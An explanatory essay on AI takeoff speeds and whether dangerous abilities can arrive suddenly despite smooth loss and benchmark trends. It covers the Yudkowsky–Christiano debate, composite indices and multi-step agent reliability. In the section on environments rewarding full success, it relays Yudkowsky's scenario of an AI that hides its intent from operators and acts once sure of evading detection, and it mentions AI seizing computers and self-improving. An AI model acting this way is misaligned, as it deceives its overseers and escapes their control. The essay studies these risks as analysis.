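# Sudden jumps in dangerous AI abilities, and why smooth measures may not show them coming

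## What the claim says

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence disagree about how much warning there will be before AI systems gain their most dangerous abilities, such as breaking into defended computer networks or designing molecular machines. AI developers track their systems' general progress with measures that change smoothly from year to year. Some researchers argue that the most dangerous abilities could still appear suddenly, and that these smooth measures would not show when. Others expect weaker versions of the abilities to appear first, and expect trends on well-chosen measures to provide warning.

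A language model learns by predicting text, and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, falls steadily as developers build larger models. In 2021 the essayist Gwern Branwen imagined asking someone who forecasts AI by extending trend lines at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet. The forecaster has no answer and offers to extend the line further. The forecaster also cannot say when models will solve a well-known test of common sense, which ability will come next, or how low the loss must go before a company can support itself by selling access to the model.

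Gwern wrote this in the comments on a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who have long disagreed about the pace of AI. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, had plotted how well successive language models predicted the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. GPT-3, which startled many observers when OpenAI released it in 2020, was only one or two years ahead of the earlier trend on his graph. Gwern accepted the graph but denied that anyone could learn much from it. In Gwern's view, nothing obvious about a loss of 0.80 bits per character shows that a model will be useful, when one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay summarising the debate, gives an example of how steady progress on such a measure could come with a sudden jump in ability. In the example, models start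 at 100 on a measure where lower scores are better, and they improve by one point a year. After twenty years they are at 80 and useless, and a year later they are at 79 and can take over the world.

### Loss, benchmarks and composite indices

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If the true continuation of "The capital of France is" is "Paris", and the model gave "Paris" a probability of one quarter, its loss on that piece is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A better model that gave "Paris" one half loses only 1 bit. The loss over a whole text is the average:

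loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(piece *i*, given the pieces before it)

People in the same debates also use two measures related to the loss, and lower is better for all three. Bits per character is the total number of bits divided by the number of characters. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, so the two models above have perplexities of 4 and 2 on that piece, as if they were choosing among four or two equally likely options.

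A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Interpreting ECI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 78% on a set of mock problems for an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. A benchmark stops being useful when nearly every system scores zero (the floor) or gets full marks (the ceiling), because even large differences between systems no longer appear in the scores. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark tends to reach its ceiling within one to three years.

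A composite index gets round this by estimating one score per model from many benchmarks together. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 41 of them. It borrows its statistics from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying approach, which places models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula now in use:

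expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its index value), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the slope, which sets how fast scores rise when capability is close to difficulty. Epoch AI chose the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. GPT-5 mini is at about 142.

The slope matters to Gwern's question because the same gain on the index can raise scores much more on one benchmark than on another. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. When a model's index value rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI cautions that other things people care about need not rise in a straight line with the index.

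An ability, or capability, is something an AI system can do when somebody directs and equips it to do it. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that bring an ability out. A qualitative ability is one where people care only whether the task gets done, such as taking control of a network. Loss and the composite index are smooth measures, which are numbers that change gradually as systems improve. The dispute is about how smooth measures relate to qualitative abilities.

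### Three claims in one

The argument that runs from Gwern's question to an alarming conclusion has three parts.

1. Some important abilities arrive suddenly.
2. The measures that change smoothly do not say when those abilities will arrive.
3. Therefore the warning before a dangerous ability may be short, or there may be none.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. An ability could grow slowly over ten years even if no one could predict from the loss curve when it would arrive. General measures would then be poor guides, although nothing sudden had happened. An ability can also arrive quickly and predictably. Chess and Go ratings predict results. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available game points, and a player rated 400 above can expect about 91%. If the best program's rating climbs by 400 points a year, it can go from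 nearly always losing to the human champion to nearly always winning in two years. A forecaster could predict which years those would be by comparing the trend in the program's rating with the champion's rating.

The statement that smooth measures don't show when particular abilities will appear is the best supported of the three, and AI developers and academic reviewers have also made it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) lists both smooth general improvement and abrupt specific improvement as distinguishing features of large models. The smooth improvement lets a developer judge, before spending the money, whether a larger model will be better overall, but not which specific things it will be able to do. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes tasks that models keep failing until developers scale up the same training method five-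 or tenfold, after which the larger model does them well. It also cites BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 language tasks on which overall results tend to improve with scale, though results on single tasks can improve gradually, jump, stay level, get worse or fluctuate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats this combination as a hazard itself, because predictable overall improvement makes it easy to keep scaling up while the unpredictability of specific abilities makes the risks hard to foresee.

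This evidence is limited because much of it concerns skills such as arithmetic, and all of it predates the models of 2025 and 2026. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives the addition of large numbers as its example of an "emergent" ability, one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Researchers also dispute how much of the unpredictability comes from the models themselves. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) cites work that attributes some of the apparent leaps to the choice of metric and to samples too small to show the intermediate steps. Loss is also sometimes informative. Another commenter in the 2021 thread pointed to a Google paper on a chatbot, in which human ratings of how sensible and specific the answers were had a nearly linear relationship with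 perplexity.

The conclusion about warning also assumes that nobody has a better measure. Gwern conceded this, and would have based forecasts on a rating of the ability to take over the world, comparable to the ratings of Go players, if one had existed and risen smoothly. No such rating existed in 2021. Epoch AI now publishes something closer to one for hacking, a separate cyber index that includes security benchmarks left out of its general index. A forecaster who uses it still has to know which value corresponds to the ability in question.

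How people should prepare depends heavily on whether the transition is gradual or sudden. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a gradual transition, researchers can test systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments can see what is coming while they still have time to act. In a sudden transition, researchers have to prepare safety methods beforehand, without trial and error on similar systems.

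### What "sudden" can mean

"Sudden" has at least three meanings in this literature. An ability can jump within a short time, with a small increase in computing power, or between one released model and the next. People who seem to disagree about the facts are sometimes using different meanings of the word.

Suppose that success at some task climbs from 5% to 95% as the computing power used for training grows tenfold. A developer who trained a series of models, each with a third more computing power than the last, would cover that range in eight steps and see the ability grow gradually. A developer who went straight to the tenfold larger model would see the ability jump from one model to the next, even though the underlying curve is the same. If those two models came out two years apart, the change may have taken up to two years, but the public would see all of it on the day the second model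 was released.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that a smooth but steep S-shaped curve could look like a break in early studies of emergent abilities, because they tested only five models spread over many orders of magnitude of scale. With many more models, its researchers found smooth curves for abilities that earlier work had classed as emergent. This is evidence against sudden jumps as computing power increases, at least for those abilities. Abilities can still jump from one release to the next, because developers increase scale in large steps. GPT-3, for example, had roughly a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2. An ability may also appear within days, without any new training, if users connect an existing model to better tools.

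### How large a jump is

The research group AI Impacts measures sudden jumps, or discontinuities, in technology in years. The size of a jump is the number of years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years it actually took. The group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, until a new development took it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. The group reports jumps of more than ten years and classes those of more than a hundred as large. Barnett estimates that GPT-3 was a jump of one or two years on the Penn Treebank, far below the ten-year threshold for reporting.

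Fast growth does not count as a jump if it follows the existing trend. If a quantity has doubled every six months for years, another doubling on schedule is not a jump, however dramatic the results. If a new system instead multiplied the quantity by 32 in six months, that would be five doublings, or two and a half years of progress, and so a jump of two years. Reaching the ten-year bar would require a gain of more than a millionfold at once. The definition therefore suits slow-moving technologies better than AI, where a two-year jump could already upset the plans of governments and developers.

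Katja Grace (2020), writing about the AI Impacts study of past technologies, gives an example of each kind. The steamship *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump that AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* puts at around 400 years of progress at the previous rate. The early Egyptian pyramids also broke the record for building height, but Grace sees them mainly as a change in the rate of growth, which began with the Pyramid of Djoser.

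Under this definition, a jump exists only relative to a stated measure, so the same invention can be a jump in output per worker but an ordinary step in cost. AI Impacts also counts no jump if a quantity stands still for a hundred years and then makes up all the expected progress at once, even though people used to the standstill would hardly have felt warned.

### Why hacking and nanotechnology are the usual examples

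In both examples, a partial version of the ability may have little effect, while the full version could be decisive. To break into a computer, an attacker needs an exploit, a working method of using a software weakness to make the system do what it should not. An exploit that gets through most of a system's defences but fails at the last may yield no access. But a successful attack can add to the attacker's power. In a scenario in the essay *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, AI systems at war with humanity gain cognitive power with every computer they seize, so each day of delay makes them harder to defeat.

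In nanotechnology, the ability at issue is designing an assembler, a proposed molecular machine that would build structures by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions. A design with one faulty step might build nothing, while a working one might build weapons or more assemblers. This ability is harder to measure than hacking, which has benchmarks, human professionals to compare against and a record of real attacks. No working assembler exists, so there is no record of performance from which to draw a trend.

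### The two camps

Christiano is the main source for the gradual view, which he set out in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" usually means the passage from useful AI to AI far beyond human ability. The economist Robin Hanson defended an earlier version of the gradual view against Yudkowsky in 2008, and Barnett argued for the same side in 2021. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the leading advocate of the sudden view, and Gwern sided with him on what can and cannot be predicted from loss. Both camps are less uniform than the labels suggest. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Much of the disagreement is about precursors, which are earlier systems that have most of the parts of a later one or do a weaker version of what it does.

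## Does a nearly complete precursor have nearly complete effects?

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that AI will transform the world gradually, because somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one. He thinks the slightly worse system would already bring almost as much economic growth and military power. Developers also have good reason to build it, because they are trying to make their systems useful. He therefore expects usefulness to rise continuously, even if qualities that nobody is trying to improve change abruptly.

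The incentive to invest earlier strengthens the argument. Suppose a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasons that six months earlier, it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collect six months of enormous profits. A rival power could likewise have spent less money earlier to gain a smaller but still large military advantage. The final system would then enter a world that weaker systems had already changed.

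Christiano also proposed a test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, as AI Impacts notes, and called one lasting months or years "moderate". *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on Christiano's argument, remarks that even his gradual scenario is much faster than any mainstream view.

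Responding to the essay in a transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that some earlier systems will, in hindsight, look like forerunners of the final one, but denies that they must have a comparable effect. He argues that a small difference can become a large one either when technology produces abilities or when those abilities produce effects in the world. For example, a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have less than 95% of the final system's ability, and one with 95% of the ability may have less than 10% of the effect.

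Yudkowsky asks where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. These examples are weaker than they look because customers tend to gather around one shop or one currency, so the runner-up may earn little even if it is nearly as good. That is a reason to doubt that any single precursor will be important, but observers who want warning can watch a whole industry. Yudkowsky grants that industries sometimes make money before they reach their most important technology, but he thinks this would not change the outcome.

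### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main example is the human species. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but far less than 10% of humans' effect on the world. He argues that if intelligence worked as Christiano expects, some other animal should have built cities slightly worse than ours.

Christiano replies that natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and the ability to do science or run an economy contributed little to that. A process can steadily improve the quality it selects for while other qualities change very quickly. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so they should get a useful equivalent of the chimpanzee long before they get the equivalent of a human.

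He adds that this one case is limited evidence. Suppose that, before looking at the history, a person who expects smooth progress would have given a one-in-three chance that usefulness would jump suddenly under a process that was not selecting for it. The jump would then raise the odds of a rival theory on which it was certain by at most a factor of three. The more plausible Christiano's explanation was beforehand, the less we can learn from the human case about intelligence in general.

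Yudkowsky answers that the case is still evidence about which designs are possible. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, yet selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans produced brains that could later master nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy without a new brain design for each. He concludes that some small changes to a chimpanzee-like mind must open up many fields at once, and that AI developers could come across such a change too, whatever they are selecting for. He also objects that Christiano never derives a curve for AI from what is known about evolution, but gives a reason why AI might differ and then returns to smooth progress as the default.

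Yudkowsky concedes that people who aim for generality should get a somewhat different curve from evolution's, and that GPT-3 already had a wide but shallow competence unlike that of any animal. They still disagree about the first truly general systems. Christiano expects designers to accept higher costs or slower systems to get generality as early as they can, so that it first appears in systems weaker than humans. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but sees no guarantee that several uneventful years would follow. The first general AI might already write code and do exact arithmetic far better than early humans could, and its developers might be excited enough to give it a hundred times more computing power.

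The human case therefore shows that such a jump is possible. It is much weaker evidence that one is likely when thousands of engineers are testing for usefulness at every step, because there is no second example of general intelligence emerging. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines Christiano's reply, which it calls "changing selection pressures". The essay reports only a slight shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and disappointment that such an influential argument had received so little discussion.

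### Environments that reward only full success

Even if an AI's ability rises smoothly, its effects may jump. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants to act against its operators and can hide 95% of the meaning of what it does. It expects to be caught, so it does nothing, and its operators see a well-behaved system. A later AI that is confident it can hide everything acts at once and causes a catastrophe. It may be only slightly more skilled than the first, and may even appear within hours of it.

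Behaviour could change this sharply if an AI acts only when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. Suppose it would lose nineteen times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. Acting would then be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 95%. Improving that chance from 50% to 94% would not change its behaviour, but a further rise to 96% would lead it to act.

The example depends on the AI judging its own chances well. A system that overrated its ability to hide would act too early and be caught, which would give people the kind of warning Christiano expects. Yudkowsky allows for some warning signs. He thinks a weaker AI might visibly avoid some actions its operators would object to, and that the operators would probably welcome this as good behaviour. If they recognised the danger and stopped, he thinks somebody else would carry on.

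In the conversations published as Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky compares GPT-3 to a driverless car that handles 99% of road situations well and is almost worthless economically. He adds that the same car could be very valuable in a new city with fenced roads and no other traffic. The value of a partial ability therefore depends on whether people can change its surroundings to avoid the situations it can't handle. Christiano had a simpler explanation for GPT-3's limited use. He thought it was still "really dumb", and that this mattered much more than the situations it failed to cover.

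Yudkowsky also argues that a small gain in an AI's ability to improve itself can change the outcome completely. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is excellent at it. Yudkowsky agrees, but he thinks the two could be a month apart, or even an hour.

### Regulation, slow adoption and world output

Christiano's test uses the growth of the world economy, but Yudkowsky thinks AI's progress would hardly affect the economy until it was too late. If an AI designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, people would not get the vaccine much sooner, because design no longer causes the delay. Perfect machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place. AI systems that could build houses cheaply would be blocked by the same rules that stop people from building them now. World output is also the sum of many small activities, so a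 large improvement in one changes the total very little. Yudkowsky therefore expects output to stay on trend until an AI can bypass these obstacles altogether, at which point he expects the world to end abruptly.

Christiano expects the delay to shrink gradually. Today's AI takes a long time to spread through the economy and very powerful AI would spread quickly, so the time for systems of intermediate power should fall somewhere in between. He sees one way slow adoption could cause a sudden change. If people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or cannot, for reasons unrelated to what it can do, and then one day become willing, he thinks a fast takeoff is very likely.

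This part of Yudkowsky's argument is about how an AI's abilities turn into effects. Regulation can keep a system's effects small for years, but it doesn't make the ability appear suddenly, and researchers can test an AI that no business is yet allowed to use. The argument is therefore a reason not to rely on economic statistics for warning, but a much weaker reason to doubt direct tests of what AI systems can do.

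*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes a fuller case against using world output as a warning sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that people want warning of what he calls the point of no return, when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk from AI. Some set of AI abilities will bring about that point after some delay, and some set will speed up the economy after some delay. Anyone who uses output as a warning sign has to show that the two sets of abilities are similar and that the two delays are too, and Kokotajlo sees little reason to think so.

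Kokotajlo describes several ways the point of no return could come before economic output accelerates. To speed up the whole economy, companies would have to automate many jobs with AI that costs less than workers do. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be far too expensive for that and still give a political faction its power. New products also need testing, factories and customers, while a war or a political takeover can be over sooner; the Spanish conquest of Mexico took Cortés two years. Governments might keep their best systems secret during a cold war. AI tools for persuasion might damage public reasoning so badly that societies could no longer deal with the problem. Kokotajlo accepts that output could also accelerate first.

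Total output can mislead even if AI develops slowly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest and grows tenfold every year, while the rest stands still. Total output grows by about 1% in the first year, 9% in the second, 82% in the third and 450% in the fourth. AI's growth rate never changed, but anyone watching only the total would have seen almost no growth in the first year and a sudden jump by the third.

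Barnett gave another reason for caution in a comment on Kokotajlo's essay. He cited the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who report that major technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo required costly reorganisation. Such a technology may even lower output at first.

Kokotajlo uses the European empires as a historical example. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. On the figures he used, world output was still on its ancient trend then, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. In his view, societies elsewhere had passed a point of no return before the acceleration was visible.

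A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* disputed its account of history, arguing that European growth was already extraordinary by 1700. The commenter gave estimates of the United Kingdom's population: 2 million in the year 1000, 3.9 million in 1500 and 8.6 million in 1700. Even at the 0.14% annual growth of the first period, the world's population would have multiplied about four thousand times between 5000 BC and 1000 AD, while the usual estimates are nearer fifty. On this reading, someone watching the right countries would have had a signal.

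Kokotajlo pointed out that these figures were for population, while his were for output. He agreed that the output of the leading countries is a better measure than the world total, and that the Industrial Revolution supports his view less than he had thought. He still held that the point of no return had passed by the time the acceleration became clear. The exchange weakens the historical example but not the argument about different abilities and different delays.

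Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by conditions that affect people's ability to respond: whether smaller failures come first, the leading systems differ from one another, people are alarmed, several groups are near the front, and the world is already changing in strange ways. None of these has a precise scale. A second version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, considers the market value of leading AI companies as a substitute and calls it significantly better than world output. Investors can react to an expected effect years before it appears in production. The same version answers the objection that some economic acceleration should come first because there are many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo suggests that AI might have to automate roughly 30% of human tasks before growth speeds up, and that by then it could probably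 also do the tasks needed for at least one kind of catastrophe.

Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did. Companies could then deploy a system and profit from it in the months or years before a much better one replaced it.

### Predictions and bets

Testing either view requires observations that would count against it. In the 2021 thread that Gwern's question came from, Barnett found it a little suspicious that the quantity said to jump was hard to measure while the one that rose smoothly was easy. If "usefulness" or "danger" has no scale, nobody can check whether it jumped. He also doubted that GPT-3 counted against the gradual view, since he knew of no one holding that view who had predicted that GPT-3's abilities were impossible or very unlikely.

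Another participant replied that some sudden abilities, such as arithmetic, are easy to measure. The participant also argued that forecasting a model's abilities from its size would be extremely valuable, so if nobody was doing it, it was probably too difficult. This reply supports the claim that general trends do not predict when particular abilities will appear, but it offers no evidence that the abilities appear suddenly.

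Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to name a jump in advance. Yudkowsky had said that events repeatedly surprised people with gradualist views, and Christiano answered that this claim required some prediction on which they differed. For his own forecast, Christiano expected AI output in any field to improve gradually until it matched human output. He would then judge the speed of takeoff by how long AI took to become twice as effective. He guessed that this doubling would take about a year, rather than weeks.

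To apply the method to AI research itself, suppose that human researchers contribute 100 units of progress a year, and that AI systems contribute 10 units in the first year and double their contribution annually. AI then contributes 20, 40 and 80 units in the next three years, and passes the human contribution in the fifth year, with 160. Total progress accelerates sharply, but by then observers have seen AI make a substantial and growing difference for several years. Christiano asked why AI should contribute almost nothing until it could suddenly do everything in days.

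Yudkowsky did not think the quantity in this argument could be measured. He asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph of "real actual AI progress". Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a fixed task, or the quality of the results a fixed budget buys. Yudkowsky agreed these would be interesting to know, but doubted they had much to do with anything important.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also agreed on too much to bet easily. Both thought that AI could become powerful enough to overwhelm humanity, that it would eventually speed up its own development, and that earlier systems would contain many of the parts of later ones. Both regarded the danger as serious at any takeoff speed, and Christiano told Yudkowsky that the difficulty of giving AI the right goals was nearly independent of that speed. Yudkowsky's more confident predictions were about the period after AI had become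 extremely powerful, when no one would be able to collect on a bet. He was mostly uncertain about the years before then, and said that a smooth approach and a sudden one were both possible. He did guess that a model about the size of GPT-3 could translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, but he would not say when, and Christiano did not find the idea surprising.

This makes Christiano's view easier to test early than Yudkowsky's. It would be wrong if some important ability arrived with no useful precursor. Yudkowsky's view allows many years of smooth progress before the end, so those years are only weak evidence against it. For the same reason, progress that is fast but smooth gives it little support. Christiano and colleagues return to this several times. Christiano is willing to accept that AI might differ from all earlier technologies, but he asks for some sign of the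 difference before the final days.

In 2021, Christiano predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming considerably before any takeover. Coding assistants have since improved through many releases and become standard tools. That fits his account, although Yudkowsky had also expected improvement, in a series of jumps.

They disagreed more clearly about money. Christiano imagined an AI industry with trillions of dollars of investment and revenue, at a time when he estimated spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. By 2025 the largest American technology companies were together spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres and chips for AI. Revenue is still well short of trillions, but investment has moved a long way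 towards what Christiano described.

Christiano underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In the autumn of 2021 he expected larger models and known methods to bring steady gains in theorem-proving and other reasoning, with systems still below human level after five years. He and Yudkowsky later estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores, with five of the six problems solved. Yudkowsky had thought this about twice as likely, so a reader who had found both views equally plausible should now favour his by about two to one on this result alone. But the gold medal had a precursor, a silver-medal score on the 2024 problems that Google DeepMind had announced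 a year earlier.

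## How steady improvement can produce sudden success

An AI system can improve steadily for years and then go from failing at a task to succeeding within a short time. At least six mechanisms could produce this pattern, and simple arithmetic shows how strong each one is. In some, the system itself gains an ability abruptly. In others, the system improves steadily but the outcome changes abruptly. In the rest, nothing changes abruptly, and people see a jump only because they compare widely separated moments.

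### Tasks with many steps

A chained task succeeds only if every step succeeds. If an AI completes each step with probability p, regardless of what happened on earlier steps, its chance of completing all n steps is p^n.

The chance of finishing hides how far the AI usually gets. It completes at least one step with probability p, at least two with probability p^2, and so on. Adding these up gives the average number of steps it completes before its first failure:

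p + p^2 + … + p^n = p(1 − p^n)/(1 − p)

The table applies both formulas to a task of 32 steps. The last column shows the longest task the AI could finish in half of its attempts.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps | Average steps completed | Length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.4% | 8.7 | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 19.4% | 15.3 | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 72.5% | 27.2 | 69 steps |
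| 0.999 | 96.8% | 31.5 | 693 steps |

As the chance of completing each step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the chance of finishing the task rises about twentyfold, while the average number of completed steps only triples. At 0.95, the AI fails to finish four times out of five but gets about halfway on average. An evaluator who records only finished tasks misses this partial progress, which gives warning of the jump in finished tasks.

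The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which shows that an AI with accuracy p on each step has probability s of finishing a task ln(s)/ln(p) steps long. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets the AI finish tasks about ten times as long with the same probability. Gains in accuracy that look small on a test of single steps can therefore greatly extend what an AI can do.

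How sudden this is in calendar time depends on how fast errors fall. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures each system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need. An AI that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

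In 2025 METR estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months. On Ord's model, success on a given task rises from 10% to 90% when the failure rate falls by a factor of about 22. That takes about four and a half doublings of the time horizon, or roughly two and a half years. If horizons doubled every four months, it would take about a year and a half. A longer task delays the rise but doesn't make it faster, as long as the failure rate keeps halving on schedule. Chaining alone therefore spreads the rise over a year or more at these rates, and a forecaster who tracks the failure rate could predict roughly when it will come.

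#### Correcting errors

The calculation assumes that one error ruins the task. Suppose instead that the AI notices and repairs four errors in five. At an accuracy of 0.95, only 1% of steps then leave an unrepaired error, and the chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 19.4% to 72.5%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, supports the idea that such repairs matter in practice. It reports that METR attributes longer time horizons mainly to better reliability and error recovery, and it cites work in which most agents had limited ability to notice and undo an early mistake.

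Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, corrected errors by voting. For each step they sampled answers from a model until one answer led every other by a set number of votes, v. If the right answer has only one wrong competitor, it wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)

At an accuracy of 0.95, requiring a lead of two votes would raise success on the 32-step task to 92%, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.5%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs, and a small OpenAI model made them all without an error. With an error rate of about one in a thousand moves, the model would have had practically no chance of doing this without voting.

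Better error correction can thus produce a large jump with no new training, but it has conditions. Voting helps only if the right answer is more common than its competitor. If each vote is right 45% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct step to 35%. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the strategy for the puzzle, which divides into small moves with exact answers. They had to discard overlong and badly formatted answers because the model otherwise repeated errors on the same steps more often than chance would explain.

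#### One hard step

A single difficult step can make both the formula and the step count misleading. Suppose an AI has 99% accuracy on each of the first 31 steps of a task and 5% on the last. Its average accuracy is 96%, which would suggest a 28% chance of finishing if every step were equally hard. Its actual chance is below 4%. If developers raise its accuracy on the last step to 95%, its chance of finishing jumps to 70%, but its average accuracy rises by less than three percentage points and the average number of completed steps rises only from 26.5 to 27.2. In this case, only testing the hard step by itself would give useful warning.

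#### How real agents differ

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy stays constant over a long task. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of these had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The researchers then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering did not. An improvement that stops earlier errors from causing later ones could therefore increase the length of task a model can complete by much more than its effect on the first turn would suggest.

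*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline rather than an established law. In one test it describes, where AI systems run a simulated vending-machine business, capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that go badly wrong and rarely recover. The number of steps in a task is also uncertain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Results also don't carry over easily from one field to another. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that AI systems controlling a body can break down after a few actions, while those using websites remain reliable over a similar number.

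Researchers also disagree about whether failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord revised the constant-rate model in February 2026 after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. If the revision is right, reliable success comes later than the first model implied. An AI's 99% horizon, the length of task it finishes 99% of the time, would be about a thousandth of its 50% horizon, rather than about a seventieth. Ord warns that these figures are deeply uncertain, because METR's own curve fits about as well and gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer.

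Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves cannot show whether an AI's failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an AI has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the rest. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks. If one constant failure rate applied to all tasks, it would complete under 4% of ten-hour tasks. It actually completes 25%, although its failure rate never changes within any task. Zhao compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence of a falling failure rate. For five leading models in the older of METR's two data sets, the runs suggested a rising rate, but only under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

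### A missing part

Some systems can perform no better than their weakest component. Suppose an AI needs four abilities to carry out a project, and scores 40, 50, 60 and 5 out of 100 on them. Its output is 5. Over several years, developers raise the first three scores to 90, but its output is still 5. Then someone raises the fourth score to 90, and output jumps from 5 to 90.

The average of the four scores rises 30 points, from 39 to 69, during the years when output stays the same, and 21 points, from 69 to 90, in the year when output jumps. An index that averages abilities would therefore show more progress before the jump than during it. The jump in output is a jump in the system, because the complete system can do something that no earlier version could.

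However, output jumps only if the weakest component improves suddenly, for example through an invention or access to a new tool. If the fourth score had risen by five points a year, output would have risen by five points a year too. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* makes a similar point about general AI. If many narrow skills each pass gradually through the human range at different times, combining them probably does not make general performance change much faster.

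A strong part may also be able to make up for a weak one. A system with excellent memory and poor reasoning may be able to look up what it cannot work out. If output depended on the average of the parts' scores, adding the missing part would raise output by less than a third.

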